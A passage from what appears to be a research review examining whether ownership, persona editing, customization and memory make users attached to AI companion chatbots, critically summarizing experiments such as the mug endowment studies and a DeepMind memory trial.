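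The researchers had handed out the mugs without regard to who liked them, so about 11 of the 22 should have changed hands. No more than four did in any of the four rounds of trading. The median seller wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that. The same students had just traded tokens that the experimenters would exchange for a fixed sum of cash, and those trades went almost exactly as economic theory predicts. Neither confusion about the rules nor haggling habits therefore explain the gap.

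Later experiments added a third group, the choosers. They had no mug, and at each price they said whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Like the sellers, they would go home with either a mug or cash.

| Experiment | Median seller | Median chooser | Median buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 students, with the price drawn at random | $5.75 | (no such group) | $2.25 |
| 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
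| 117 students, with price tags left on the mugs | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Choosers' valuations of the mug were much closer to buyers' than to sellers', so most of the gap came from reluctance to give up the mug and little from reluctance to spend money. Kahneman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Knetsch that involved no prices. When students were offered a choice between a mug and a bar of Swiss chocolate, 56% took the mug. Among students who already had the mug and could swap it for chocolate, 89% kept it. Only 10% of those who started with the chocolate traded it for a mug.

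People valued a mug more within minutes of owning it, which the researchers took as evidence that sentimental attachment had not caused the effect. Ownership can apparently raise value without labour or shared history, so users might value even a preset chatbot character more if it feels like theirs. But valuing a mug more after a few minutes is very different from forming a bond with it.

Kahneman and colleagues add that owners have no reason to hold out for a high price if they can easily buy a perfect substitute for less. The endowment effect should therefore be weak for a chatbot with default settings, because anyone who gives it up can open an identical one a minute later. A companion with a year of stored conversations is much harder to replace. Some of the extra value a user places on it is reasonable, because they would lose something useful by giving it up.

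### Is it loss or ownership?

Kahneman and colleagues attribute the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. A seller thinks about losing a mug, while a chooser thinks about gaining one. In *Bad riddance or good rubbish* (2009), Morewedge, Shu and colleagues point out that sellers, unlike buyers, both own a mug and stand to lose it. People may value a possession because they associate it with themselves, whether or not they expect parting with it to hurt.

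To separate the two explanations, the researchers let some people who already had a mug bid for a second, identical one. These buyers were not at risk of losing a mug, and a second mug is usually less useful than the first, but they still offered about as much as sellers demanded. In another experiment, people who traded mugs on behalf of others traded at higher prices when they owned the same mug themselves.

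This is good evidence that ownership can produce the gap by itself, but it did not settle the debate. Morewedge and Giblin (2015) review several other theories in *Explanations of the endowment effect*, including one that sellers compare an offer with the market price and refuse what looks like a bad deal. That theory explains little about companions, because they have no resale market.

The distinction between loss aversion and ownership matters more, because the two explanations lead to different predictions about everyday use. If loss aversion is the full explanation, users feel reluctant only when they think about leaving, and the chatbot seems no better to them the rest of the time. If people value what they associate with themselves, the chatbot should seem better all along. Ownership plays much of a role in how a bond grows only if the second explanation is right.

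### A companion on loan

A user's legal claim to a companion is weak, because the company keeps the model, rents out access and can change the product. Reb and Connolly (2007), in *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect*, tested how much a legal claim matters. Some of their 99 students in Singapore kept a chocolate bar on their desks during an unrelated task, without being told it was theirs. The rest saw a bar only afterwards. In each group, the researchers then told some students that they owned a bar and could exchange it for money, and offered the others a choice between a bar and money.

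Students who had kept the bar on their desks valued it at 1.72 Singapore dollars on average, compared with 1.35 for those who had not. Hearing that they owned a bar made no significant difference (1.60 against 1.47). A second experiment, with 96 students and university mugs, had similar results, with averages of 3.84 against 3.00 dollars for possession and 3.58 against 3.30 for ownership. The effect of possession was about *d* = 0.47 in both experiments. Possession also made students feel more strongly that the bar or mug was theirs, and this feeling statistically accounted for the higher valuations.

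The experiments had about 100 students each, so they could have missed a modest effect of legal ownership, and Walasek and colleagues found that building a product raised its value mainly for legal owners. Still, Reb and Connolly give good reason to think people can feel they own something they are merely holding. Having a companion on their phone that responds only to them is probably close enough to possession to create that feeling.

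The company's power to change the companion is a bigger problem than the user's lack of legal title. *Kind of Mine Kind of Not*, a qualitative study of 25 consumers, argues that digital objects can be real possessions but may not let users do what they imagine they can. A user may assume that a character will stay as they wrote it. Their feeling of ownership then depends on a belief about control that could be false, and they may not find out until the company releases an update.

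### Ownership in studies of chatbots

Siemon, Strohmann and Islam (2026) did the most direct research on companions in *Me and my Replika*. They use the idea of a perceived affordance, which is something a user believes an object lets them do, such as pull a door open by its handle. They first ran a computational analysis of 119,831 Replika reviews to find perceptions related to ownership. They then linked these perceptions to the mechanisms that produce ownership in a pilot study, and varied the companion's design features in two controlled experiments.

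The features affected ownership only by changing what users thought the companion made possible. Those perceptions then affected ownership through the mechanisms that produce it. A product's feature list is therefore a poor guide to how much ownership its users feel. A persona editor doesn't increase ownership for a user who never opens it, and it may not do so much for one whose character doesn't follow the instructions.

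People can also react differently to the same feature. In Communications of the ACM, the chatbot researcher Gnewuch describes a study in which novices often liked humanlike touches such as emojis and delayed replies, while experienced users typically found them annoying or distracting. If a feature increases some people's sense of ownership and reduces that of others, an average across both groups could hide these effects.

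The finding by Siemon and colleagues supports, with a condition, the first premise of the argument, that features can make people feel a system is theirs. It has the usual weakness of research on indirect effects, because experimenters can randomly assign features but not perceptions. Already thinking of a companion as theirs may lead people to judge it easier to control.

Siemon and colleagues also found that perceived intelligence contributed to ownership, which is hard to reconcile with Sun's work on smart products. The results may differ because intelligence serves a different purpose in each kind of product. A smart vacuum cleaner takes over a job its owner used to do. A companion's job is to respond to its user, so greater intelligence may make it seem better suited to that person without taking over any of their tasks. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by varying only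 the apparent intelligence of both a companion and a household device.

Fröbel (2025), in *How psychological ownership contributes to the emergence of a parasocial preference*, reports that the three motives named by Pierce and colleagues promote ownership of a chatbot, and that ownership contributes to a parasocial preference for that chatbot. In the same results, this preference leads to loyalty and willingness to pay a premium. "Parasocial" describes one-sided relationships, such as a viewer's with a television presenter.

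Fröbel used structural equation modelling, which estimates a set of linked regressions together and checks how well they fit the correlations in the data. The researcher chooses the direction of each effect beforehand, and similar correlations could arise if people came to prefer a chatbot first and only then began to think of it as theirs. People can also be loyal to a brand of coffee and willing to pay extra for it. The study makes it plausible that ownership goes with commitment to a particular chatbot, but it is much weaker evidence that ownership leads anyone to seek comfort from it.

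### Partners and co-owners

Some users regard their companion as a person, and believe a person can't be owned. Such a user might reject the statement "this chatbot is mine" out of respect and still be miserable without it. On a questionnaire, they would score low on ownership and high on attachment. One clear case like this would show that attachment doesn't require psychological ownership, although ownership could still strengthen other users' attachment.

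This position may be less common than it sounds. The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues studied were often deeply attached to chatbots while denying that the chatbots had sentience or rights. People who hold that view have no moral reason to reject ownership, but they may have another reason. If a user can make a partner more affectionate by editing a line of text, the affection may seem less convincing. Control would then increase ownership but damage the relationship. The theory of ownership doesn't predict this damage, because control is one of its three routes to ownership.

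In interviews for Community Data Science Collective's *When AI Feels Like a Confidant*, long-term users of AI companions often treated what they had disclosed as belonging to both them and the AI. In the theory of privacy between people, telling someone a secret makes them a co-owner of it, with a share in the duty to protect it. The researchers call the chatbot version "simulated co-ownership" because the company, not the AI, decides what happens to the information.

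Many of these users knew that and distrusted the company's policies, but they still trusted the AI as a partner. Some protected themselves by using a pseudonym, holding certain things back or not sending images, while others decided the comfort was worth the risk to their data.

In these cases, the user feels that they own the information and that the AI is a co-owner, which is an odd role for a possession. According to Pierce and colleagues' theory, confiding in a chatbot is a way of investing oneself in it, so it should make the chatbot feel more like "mine". The interviews suggest that confiding can instead create a sense of "ours".

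Making something with a partner need not weaken the sense of owning it. *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect* (Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser, 2022) reports an experiment in which 128 children in Britain and India made foam monsters, either individually or in pairs. Children in both groups valued their creation above an identical copy, and working with a partner did not reduce the effect. The partner was a classmate with half of the pieces, though, whereas a chatbot user's partner is a model that does most of the writing. The paper cites earlier work in which adults were more likely to credit ownership to people who contributed labour than to people who contributed ideas. By that standard, a user who typed a two-sentence description might have little claim to the character, even in their own view.

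### "My car" and "my friend"

In English, "my" can describe a possession or a relationship. I may repaint, lend or sell "my car", but not "my friend". Whichever sense users have in mind when they say "my chatbot", we would expect them to be reluctant to switch to another one and willing to pay to keep it. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two senses by measuring loyalty or price, though they can in other situations.

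| Situation | If it is "mine" like a car | If it is "mine" like a friend |
|---|---|---|
| The user gains more control over it | It feels more like mine | The relationship may feel less real |
| Thousands of strangers use the same character | It feels less like mine | The user may be jealous, but the bond can survive |
| The service closes and refunds everything | The refund makes up for much of the loss | The refund is beside the point |
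| The user has had a terrible day | No prediction | The user goes to it for comfort |

The last row matters most for the argument about attachment because comfort is the part that possession doesn't explain. Evidence that a feature increases ownership is therefore not enough to show that it increases attachment.

The two senses can also occur together. A dog is legally property, and its owner decides what it eats and where it sleeps, yet people turn to their dogs for comfort and grieve when they die. "My dog" may be a better model for a companion app than "my car" or "my friend", because the owner has a lot of control and the dog responds. But the love and comfort probably come from living with the dog rather than from owning it, and ownership mostly determines which dog a person lives with.

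Some evidence suggests the same is true of chatbots. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had AI companions while they used a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, these people perceived the new chatbot in much the same way as their own companions. If companions appealed to people mainly because they felt like "mine", people should have continued to see their own companions clearly more favorably than a new chatbot that nobody had personalized.

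The result has other possible explanations. Three weeks of conversation may create a sense of ownership through familiarity, and people who already have a companion are probably quicker to warm to another. Users who perceive the two chatbots similarly may also still miss one more than the other. To isolate ownership, researchers could give everyone the same unfamiliar character, tell half that it is theirs alone and the other half that they share it with thousands of people, and then compare how many in each group return to it after a bad day.

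## Customization and persona editing: does making a chatbot bind its maker?

A user who writes a backstory for a chatbot puts in effort, takes some control over how the character behaves, brings it closer to their own taste, and perhaps puts something of themselves into it. Any of these could make the character matter more to them.

### Four ingredients in one feature

Suppose a company gives a persona editor to a random half of its new users, and that half chats for twice as long as the users who kept the default. The editor caused the difference, but the company still doesn't know why.

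| Ingredient | What we should see if this is what binds users |
|---|---|
| Effort | A character that took an evening to write matters more than the same character written in five minutes |
| Control | Being able to change the character matters, even to a user who changes nothing |
| Fit | A character that a stranger wrote binds just as well, provided it suits the user equally |
| Self-expression | A character that carries the user's own values or history matters more than one that is merely pleasant to talk to |

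If users become attached because a chatbot suits their taste, removing the persona editor would achieve little, because a system that learned their taste by itself would have the same effect. If they become attached because of the effort they put into customizing it, a menu of preset personalities should be fairly harmless. Most experiments so far have changed several factors at once, which makes it hard to tell these explanations apart.

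### Ten minutes with a homemade avatar

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One saw no avatar, another picked an animal avatar from a small gallery, and the third typed a description, such as a wise old owl in reading glasses, which an image model used to draw the avatar.

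People who generated an avatar reported more rapport with the chatbot than people who picked one, averaging 3.96 against 3.53 on a five-point scale (*d* of about 0.5). Across all three groups, the avatar condition accounted for an estimated 4% of the variation in rapport (ω² = .040). Brandt and Wang conclude that creative agency builds rapport.

Results from the group without an avatar cast doubt on this conclusion. The researchers had predicted that either kind of avatar would lead to more rapport than having none, but neither difference was significant. People without an avatar felt roughly as much rapport as people who had designed one, although with about 54 people in each group, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Perhaps generating an avatar raised rapport a little and picking one from a gallery lowered it a little. The conversations give some support for the gallery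 effect, because people with a gallery avatar were more likely to spend their ten minutes discussing the AI system itself, and rapport tended to be lower in such conversations.

Even if designing an avatar raises rapport, the experiment can't show why. Typing a description takes a few seconds of effort, gives the user control over the picture, produces an animal they like and lets them express a sense of humour, and any of these could be the reason. Brandt and Wang think psychological ownership explains the result, but they did not measure ownership.

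Rapport after ten minutes is also weak evidence of attachment. The questionnaire asked whether people felt strongly connected, comfortable and respected, and whether they felt the chatbot cared about what they said. Someone could agree with all four after talking to a friendly stranger on a train, then never think of the stranger again. Nobody in the experiment had the chance to miss the chatbot or go back to it after a bad day. High rapport might be how an attachment starts, but researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks to find out.

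Brandt and Wang cite two earlier experiments on customization. In one, Vossen and colleagues found that personalizing a chatbot's avatar and personality strengthened the therapeutic bond, the working relationship between a client and a therapist. This bond is closer to attachment than rapport is, though a client can work well with a therapist without being attached to them. In the other, Wang and Sweetser found that customizing a video game avatar increased players' identification with it more than its actual resemblance to them did. This suggests that the act of customizing can matter apart from the result, but the finding may not apply to companion chatbots, because a game avatar represents the player and a companion does not.

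### A chatbot that copies its user

The same experiment tested a form of personalization based on language style matching. This is psychologists' term for the way two people who get on well tend to use small words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, at similar rates. For half of the participants, the software analysed their last five messages before each reply and turned the result into an instruction, such as to adopt a casual and friendly tone. For the other half, the chatbot kept to one helpful and moderately formal style. Participants didn't know which version they had.

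People found the chatbot with the fixed style more satisfying (*d* = 0.35), more personal and more humanlike than the version that copied. They also rated it higher for adaptiveness (4.14 against 3.74), even though only the copying version was really adapting to them. The match between user and chatbot declined from turn to turn with the fixed style and held steady with the copying, although the average match was about the same in both.

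Brandt and Wang suspect that the shifts in tone made the chatbot seem incoherent, as if it kept breaking character. This is plausible but untested. Another possible explanation is that the software tried to make the chatbot write like the user, and someone who writes in clipped, irritable sentences may not want replies in the same style. The method was also crude, and a system that picked up a user's habits slowly over months might avoid the sudden shifts.

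The results from both halves of the study are tentative. The researchers tested seven main outcomes, and the avatar condition significantly affected only rapport (*p* = .013). A strict correction for seven tests would require a *p* value below about .007, and neither the rapport result nor the one for satisfaction (*p* = .009) would pass.

### Work that raises ownership

Better evidence that effort matters comes from people who write with AI. In an earlier experiment, Joshi and Vogel assigned people prompt lengths ranging from 3 to 150 words, and those who wrote longer prompts felt that the stories were more their own. But few users would accept a compulsory word count, so Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, made short prompts tiresome to submit instead.

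In the first experiment, 29 participants each wrote prompts for short stories using three versions of the software. The first version had an ordinary button. In the other two, anyone who wrote fewer than 150 words had to do extra work: one required holding the button down for up to a minute, and the other required pushing a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Each additional word reduced the time or the number of pushes. In a second experiment, 30 new participants used the same three versions and also saw AI-generated questions about their story whenever they paused.

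| Version | Median words | Median ownership (0–100) | Median words with AI questions | Median ownership with AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary button | 15 | 28.3 | 19 | 39.5 |
| Hold the button | 35 | 41.0 | 155 | 59.1 |
| Push the slider | 49 | 47.5 | 150.5 | 49.4 |

In both experiments, the tiresome versions produced longer prompts and a stronger feeling of ownership. The AI questions added more than 100 words to the prompts but did not significantly raise ownership further. Joshi and Vogel suggest that thinking matters more than typing. The correlations are consistent with this, since ownership correlated more strongly with how mentally demanding people found the task (0.50 and 0.62) than with the number of words (0.28 and 0.37). One participant said that having to work for the story made the connection to it slightly deeper.

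However, the evidence that extra words add nothing is weak. Among people who had to hold the button, median ownership was 18 points higher with the AI questions than without them, and a comparison of two groups of about 30 can easily miss a difference of that size. A bigger problem is that everyone started with the ordinary button, so they had warmed up by the time they reached the other versions.

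Stories here also resembled the prompts more closely when the prompts were longer, so people who put in more effort got something closer to what they had in mind. Persona editing must often have the same effect. A 200-word description of a ship's captain takes more effort to write than a 10-word one, and leaves the model less room to invent a captain the user doesn't like.

In *IKEA effect and empathy for robots* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2025), 40 adults in Japan spent about 45 minutes assembling a dog-shaped Lego robot, either in pairs or separately. Before and after, they answered 12 questions about their empathy for the robot and for the other participant in the room.

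The paper's abstract contradicts itself, saying both that assembly promoted empathy for the robot and that empathy did not change significantly between the two questionnaires. The analysis supports the first statement. Average empathy rose from 34.85 to 38.40 on a scale from 12 to 60, a difference of about *d* = 0.4 (*p* = .012). Nearly all of the reliable change was in cognitive empathy (taking the robot's perspective and imagining its situation). Affective empathy (worry and concern for the robot) did not rise significantly.

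It is less clear that building the robot caused the change, because no group spent the same time with a ready-made one. At the first questionnaire, people had seen the dog only in a video. By the second, they had handled it for most of an hour and then watched it move for five minutes, and familiarity alone might have made it easier to imagine things from a dog's point of view. Empathy for the other participant stayed the same, so people weren't simply giving higher answers the second time. But the pairs, who shared the work of building one dog, gained at least as much empathy for it (3.95 points) as people who built one alone (3.15), which we wouldn't expect if effort were responsible.

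Tsumura and Yamada also describe an earlier experiment in which people who set up a robot themselves did think better of it and of their interaction with it. Feelings of ownership and accomplishment helped to explain this, while seeing the set-up as a chore had the opposite effect. In another study they cite, customizing a chatbot had no direct effect on trust.

### Tailoring without labour

Only one of the experiments separates the effects of effort and tailoring, and it involved apps rather than AI partners. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on their phones. For 240 of them, a language model wrote a small app to help, and the other 60 received a fixed app.

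All 240 participants answered three questions about what motivated them and what mattered in their lives, but the researchers gave the model the answers from only half of them. Separately, half of the 240 could ask in plain language for up to three changes to their app. The table shows how strongly each of the four groups felt that the app was theirs, on a five-point scale.

| | Could not revise the app | Could revise the app |
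|---|---|---|
| Model did not see the answers | 2.88 | 2.80 |
| Model saw the answers | 3.49 | 3.16 |

Tailoring alone raised the sense of ownership by *d* = 0.42 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.77). The researchers had not planned this as their main test and did not correct for the number of outcomes they examined, so the result needs replicating. Still, it suggests that people can come to feel a product is theirs without working on the product itself.

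In the comparison with the plain app, the chance to revise made no detectable difference to ownership or to any of the other ten outcomes. Average ownership is slightly lower with revising in both rows of the table, and the combined difference is about *d* = −0.15 (95% interval roughly −0.4 to 0.1). Revising may therefore have reduced ownership a little or done nothing, but it is unlikely to have raised it by much.

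Among people who could revise their app, those who did so more often felt less ownership of it. Average ownership was 3.49 after one request, 3.08 after two and 2.57 after three. People chose how often to revise, so this pattern may reflect poor first apps, which gave people more reason to keep asking, rather than an effect of revising itself. Ahmed and colleagues favour this explanation because ratings of how well the app suited people fell with each request, while their sense of agency did not.

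They also present the study as evidence against the IKEA effect, which goes too far. They argue that the version with both tailoring and revising was the most mentally demanding yet among the lowest on ownership, but their own averages rank it second of the four on ownership. Revising was also unusually frustrating. For each request, the model rewrote the whole app from the original plan without access to the current version or the earlier requests, so a third request could undo the first. One participant liked the second version best but was left with a later one. Norton and colleagues found that labour raises value only when it succeeds, and much of this labour probably failed. A persona editor, by contrast, keeps the existing text, so a user can improve a character one line at a time.

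Tailoring also involves more than fit. People saw their own interests reflected in the app, which is a kind of self-expression, and this may also have made the few minutes they spent on the questions feel worthwhile. Ahmed and colleagues cite an experiment on AI-written text by Draxler and colleagues that found the reverse of their own result. In that experiment, more influence over the text raised ownership, but personalization alone did not. Both findings could hold if people need to recognize themselves in what the system produces, whether because they steered it or because someone used what they had said. If this is right, the hours spent on a character matter less than whether its maker can recognize their own choices in its replies.

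The experiments measured ownership, rapport or empathy, not attachment, and most did so within an hour. Only Brandt and Wang used a chatbot meant as a companion.

### What people who customize say

People who have used a customized chatbot for months can describe things that a short experiment misses. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) collected written answers from 169 people in the US and Britain who had customized an AI in a lasting way, most often ChatGPT. Their reasons were mainly practical. About 83% wanted more useful help, 40% wanted emotional support or company, and only 10% wanted the AI to be an extension of themselves.

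Some of the answers fit the worry about persona editing. Users wrote that customizing the AI had strengthened the bond, that they felt more attached, or that they were proud to have built something of their own. Some felt obliged to keep using or maintaining the AI because of the effort they had put in. One worried that they now thought of asking the AI before trying things themselves, which "might cause a dependency".

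Other users customized for the opposite purpose. Nearly a fifth wanted an AI that would challenge them more, and a few made theirs less friendly. "I'd rather it be colder, so I feel a bit more in control," one said. Another saw no effect on the relationship, because the underlying system stayed the same however they customized it. For these people control works against a bond, so a study that treated everyone who had opened the settings as one group would mix users who wanted a friend with users who didn't.

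Customization may be linked more closely to reliance than to attachment. Some participants said they trusted the answers more because they had set the AI's tone, sources and limits themselves. Skjuve and colleagues did not check whether these answers were more accurate, and they warn that customizing may inflate trust. They also cite an experiment by Song and colleagues in which people who had customized an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed. Users who forgive a chatbot's mistakes may still notice them but be slower to stop relying on it, and this could happen even if they feel no attachment to it.

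The survey is limited as evidence about causes because everyone in it had customized an AI. Of the 1,071 people who started, the researchers screened out 858, mostly or entirely because they could not give a definite yes to the question about lasting customization. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether customizers are more attached than other users. People who wrote a persona, found it disappointing and went back to the default are probably missing too. The researchers also asked how having customized the AI "affects your relationship with it", which encourages people to report an effect.

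*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 22,374 posts from the Character.AI forum on Reddit, shows how much work a character can take. Users described filling a character's definition to its limit, supplying sample dialogue and rewriting replies to steer the next one. One summarized the plot every four messages because the character kept forgetting it. Another had specified that a character was shorter than they were, but the replies repeatedly described him as towering over them.

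A language model classified 19.8% of the posts as mentioning emotional attachment. That share may be too high, because when the researchers checked 400 posts by hand, they found 33 that described an emotional outcome of any kind, while the model had marked 74. Their category also combined fondness, grief and what users called addiction.

Ma and colleagues did not test whether the users who put the most work into their characters were the most attached to them. People are also more likely to post about a character that forgets the plot than about one that works well, so forum posts will overstate how much work characters usually take. One post in the paper counts against the idea that users must write a character to bond with it. The user was sobbing because a favourite character had vanished. Someone else had created the character, though the user had made the stories they played out together.

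Rob, a software engineer whom Tait interviewed, has probably put more work into a companion than almost anyone else. His partner, Lani, is a freckled 27-year-old theatre enthusiast who runs on a platform he programmed, which uses several language models at once. They had been together for 18 months, and he seems very attached to her, as we would expect if effort increases attachment. But he says the relationship began while he was caring for two sick relatives and struggling mentally, when his friends and family were not much help. Those circumstances could explain both the attachment and the programming. Rob also moderates a forum about AI partners, so a journalist is more likely to find him than an engineer who built a companion and quickly lost interest.

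### Naming, teaching and raising a companion

Some users treat creating a character more like raising a child than building something. They name it, correct its mistakes, tell it about the world and watch it develop. One person surveyed by Skjuve and colleagues said that seeing the "magnificent being" they had created was a little like watching their children do well at school. Another asked the AI whether it wanted a name, reasoning that a best friend should have a say. About 41% of participants had involved the AI in its own customization, though many only wanted help with the wording.

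Caring for something differs from building it because a dependent creature keeps needing its caregiver. Caregiving could therefore explain why users stay attached to a character that is never finished.

De Freitas makes caregiving central to his account of AI companions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, he argues that companions behave as if they had feelings and inner lives, which leads users to feel responsible for them and pressured to look after them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also lists a tendency to make users protective among potentially harmful traits, but describes the causes and effects it proposes as speculative.

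Caring for an AI may also deepen the bond, as parents and pet owners become devoted to those they look after. Owners grew devoted to the virtual pets of the 1990s too, which "died" if they weren't fed, so the creature doesn't have to be alive. But psychologists distinguish giving care from being attached. A small child is attached to a parent and runs to them when frightened. The parent loves the child and suffers when they are apart, but does not normally go to a toddler for comfort. If users raise a companion as a parent raises a child, we should expect them to stay close to it and be upset by its loss, but not necessarily to use it as a safe haven.

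Companions blur the distinction between giving and receiving care because the same character can ask for reassurance in the morning and give it in the evening, as friends and spouses do. Caring for the character might deepen the bond by making it seem mutual, or it might just produce guilt. A user who stays up another half hour because the character says it will be lonely is giving care, but their reluctance to leave is poor evidence of attachment, and they may be relieved when they close the app.

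The robot study was a small test of whether building something is enough to make people protective of it. Tsumura and Yamada asked participants whether they would want to protect the Lego dog if others took advantage of it. This was one of a set of questions on affective empathy, and scores on that set did not rise significantly after 45 minutes of assembly. However, the dog could not ask for anything, and with 40 participants the study could have missed a modest increase.

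Users who correct a companion are only partly teaching it, since a correction leaves the underlying model unchanged. But the forum users studied by Ma and colleagues often said they trained their characters through edits, ratings or their own good writing, and some believed that other people's fantasies had trained the characters to be domineering. Believing this may matter more to attachment than how the system works. Someone who thinks they have spent a year raising a character has a reason to stay that a technically minded user lacks, even if both have typed the same words.

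Naming is the easiest of these acts to study because it takes seconds and adds almost nothing to how well the character fits the user. It can also come late in a relationship. Vera told Tait that she began calling Theodore, her customized version of Claude, "Teddy" only after they had declared their love, so the nickname can't have started the bond, though it may have strengthened it. To test whether naming has an effect by itself, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to name a companion and give others the same companion already named.

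An experiment on caregiving would need a more careful design, because two things can make a user feel responsible for a companion. One is the user's own actions, such as naming and teaching it. The other is the companion saying that it is lonely or frightened, which is relationship-seeking behaviour that a developer can switch on or off.

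## Memory: does being remembered create a bond?

A user who wants a chatbot to play a gruff ship's captain has to write that persona, whereas a chatbot with memory collects information about its user during ordinary conversation. So if memory makes people attached, pride in their own work is unlikely to be the reason. A more natural explanation is that people bond with partners who know them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that as AI systems become more personalized, they may give users the impression of a deeper relationship.

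In two large randomized trials that tested memory directly, it did little to strengthen users' bond with the AI. Users themselves describe memory as playing a much bigger role.

### Why memory might bind people

The best-known argument comes from social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. As Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues explain in *Tailored to you* (2026), the theory holds that people become close by telling each other about themselves. This self-disclosure varies in breadth (the range of topics, and the detail and time given to each) and depth (how personal the information is). New acquaintances might exchange safe facts about work and the weather, while friends cover more subjects and more private ones.

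Without memory, a chatbot can't build on what a user has already disclosed. Someone who talked about their divorce on Monday has to explain it again on Tuesday. Memory removes this obstacle, but the theory describes friends disclosing to each other, and a chatbot has no private life to talk about unless it invents one.

Some users seem to follow the path the theory predicts. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes people who expressed dependency after telling a companion about their problems and receiving support. However, people with more problems may also have had more to disclose and needed more support.

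A second argument is that it feels good to be known. When a friend asks how Tuesday's interview went, you can tell they were thinking about you. Software can store that detail with almost no effort, and most users know this, so the same question from a chatbot is weaker evidence of care. Users may or may not take this into account in the moment.

The third argument is that a shared history gives two people some reason to prefer each other to equally pleasant strangers. After a year together, they have jokes and references that nobody else would understand. A rival chatbot may run on a better model, but it doesn't have the history that a user has built up with their current one.

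These arguments lead to different expectations. If memory creates a bond by encouraging disclosure, it should first make people reveal more and then make them feel closer. If it does so by making users feel known, they should feel better understood as soon as the chatbot brings up something they said. If it does so by building a shared past, it should have very little effect in the first week and much more after a year.

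### What teenagers say about a shared past

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied overreliance on companion chatbots using 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. They propose that three components make a chatbot seem to give something back: its replies fit what the user has just said, it appears to have its own personality, and past conversations seem to remain part of an ongoing relationship. They call the last component relational continuity.

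Some users worked hard to preserve their characters by correcting details the characters had forgotten, saving prompts and copying old conversations into new accounts. One kept reminding a character of details, but it kept forgetting them. Another said they could recreate a character on a different service, but it would not feel like the same companion.

These users wanted more than stored facts. One asked to have a character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back. A chatbot could recall every detail of a user's life and still seem like a stranger if an update changed how it talked. Continuity therefore depends on the model and persona as well as memory.

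The posts are good evidence that memory matters to some people who are already attached, but much weaker evidence that memory made them attached. The researchers selected posts using terms related to attachment, distress and overuse, so a teenager who liked a chatbot with memory but didn't mind when it forgot something would probably not be in the sample. Nobody verified the users' ages. Namvarpour and colleagues also present their three components as a way to study these relationships, and don't claim that the components cause attachment or dependence.

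The accounts also raise the possibility that a chatbot's forgetfulness strengthens attachment, because users have to do more work, and research on effort suggests that work can make people value a thing more. Better memory would remove the need for reminders, along with any attachment that reminding had produced. Nobody has measured how this effect compares with the effect of being remembered.

### Five days of relationship advice

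Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a randomized trial with 992 adults. On each of five days, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes talking to a chatbot about a set topic, such as personal boundaries or a difficult conversation they needed to have. Before the trial, they had all answered a long survey about their personality, values, hobbies and recent life events.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The control version kept nothing between sessions. The memory version received a summary of all earlier conversations, updated every night. The survey version received a profile based on the person's survey answers that stayed the same all week. The researchers instructed the model in both personalized versions to use this information subtly and not to mention having it. People still rated these versions as much more personalized than the control (*d*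 = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the survey profile).

After every session, participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot by choosing one of seven pictures. Each showed two circles, one for the participant and one for the AI, with different amounts of overlap. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups. Average closeness over the week was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the survey group, and the differences were not significant.

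The published figures are enough to work out how large an effect the trial could have missed. The estimated difference between memory and control was 0.025 points, with a *z* value of 0.193. Since *z* is the estimate divided by its standard error, the standard error was 0.025 / 0.193, or about 0.13. The 95% interval is therefore

0.025 ± 1.96 × 0.13, or about −0.23 to 0.28 points.

The interval for memory's effect on closeness runs from a decrease of almost a quarter of a point to an increase of a little more than that. For comparison, four more days of conversation raised closeness by about 0.6 points whether or not the chatbot remembered anything. People's average scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so even the top of the interval would be a very small effect (*d* below 0.2). (Akbulut and colleagues use a different divisor for closeness, so their *d* values aren't directly comparable.)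 The null result is therefore informative, at least for closeness in the first week.

The trial's closest thing to a measure of attachment was how comfortable people would be asking the chatbot for advice on personal issues, which is somewhat related to using it as a safe haven. Memory made no significant difference to this either. By the end of the week, people in all groups were more comfortable asking the chatbot than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert.

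A few exploratory results went against the usual worry. People who had used the memory version agreed less than the control group that it is acceptable to seek advice (*d* = −0.23) or emotional care (*d* = −0.16) from chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these results for the number of outcomes they examined, so they may be due to chance.

### Paperclips and disclosures

To measure overreliance, the researchers ended the trial by asking participants to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. Participants expected to earn ten cents for each physically possible use, plus two dollars if every use on their list was possible. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were meant to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. Participants therefore believed that copying every suggestion would cost them money,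 but the researchers paid everyone the full bonus afterwards.

Akbulut and colleagues defined overreliance as the number of impossible suggestions that a person copied.

| Suggestions accepted | Memory group compared with control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0.12 more | −0.27 to 0.51 |
| Plausible | 0.48 more | 0.06 to 0.90 |

The main result, in the first row, shows no evidence that memory caused overreliance. The increase in plausible suggestions (*d* = 0.17) was an exploratory finding that was not corrected for multiple tests.

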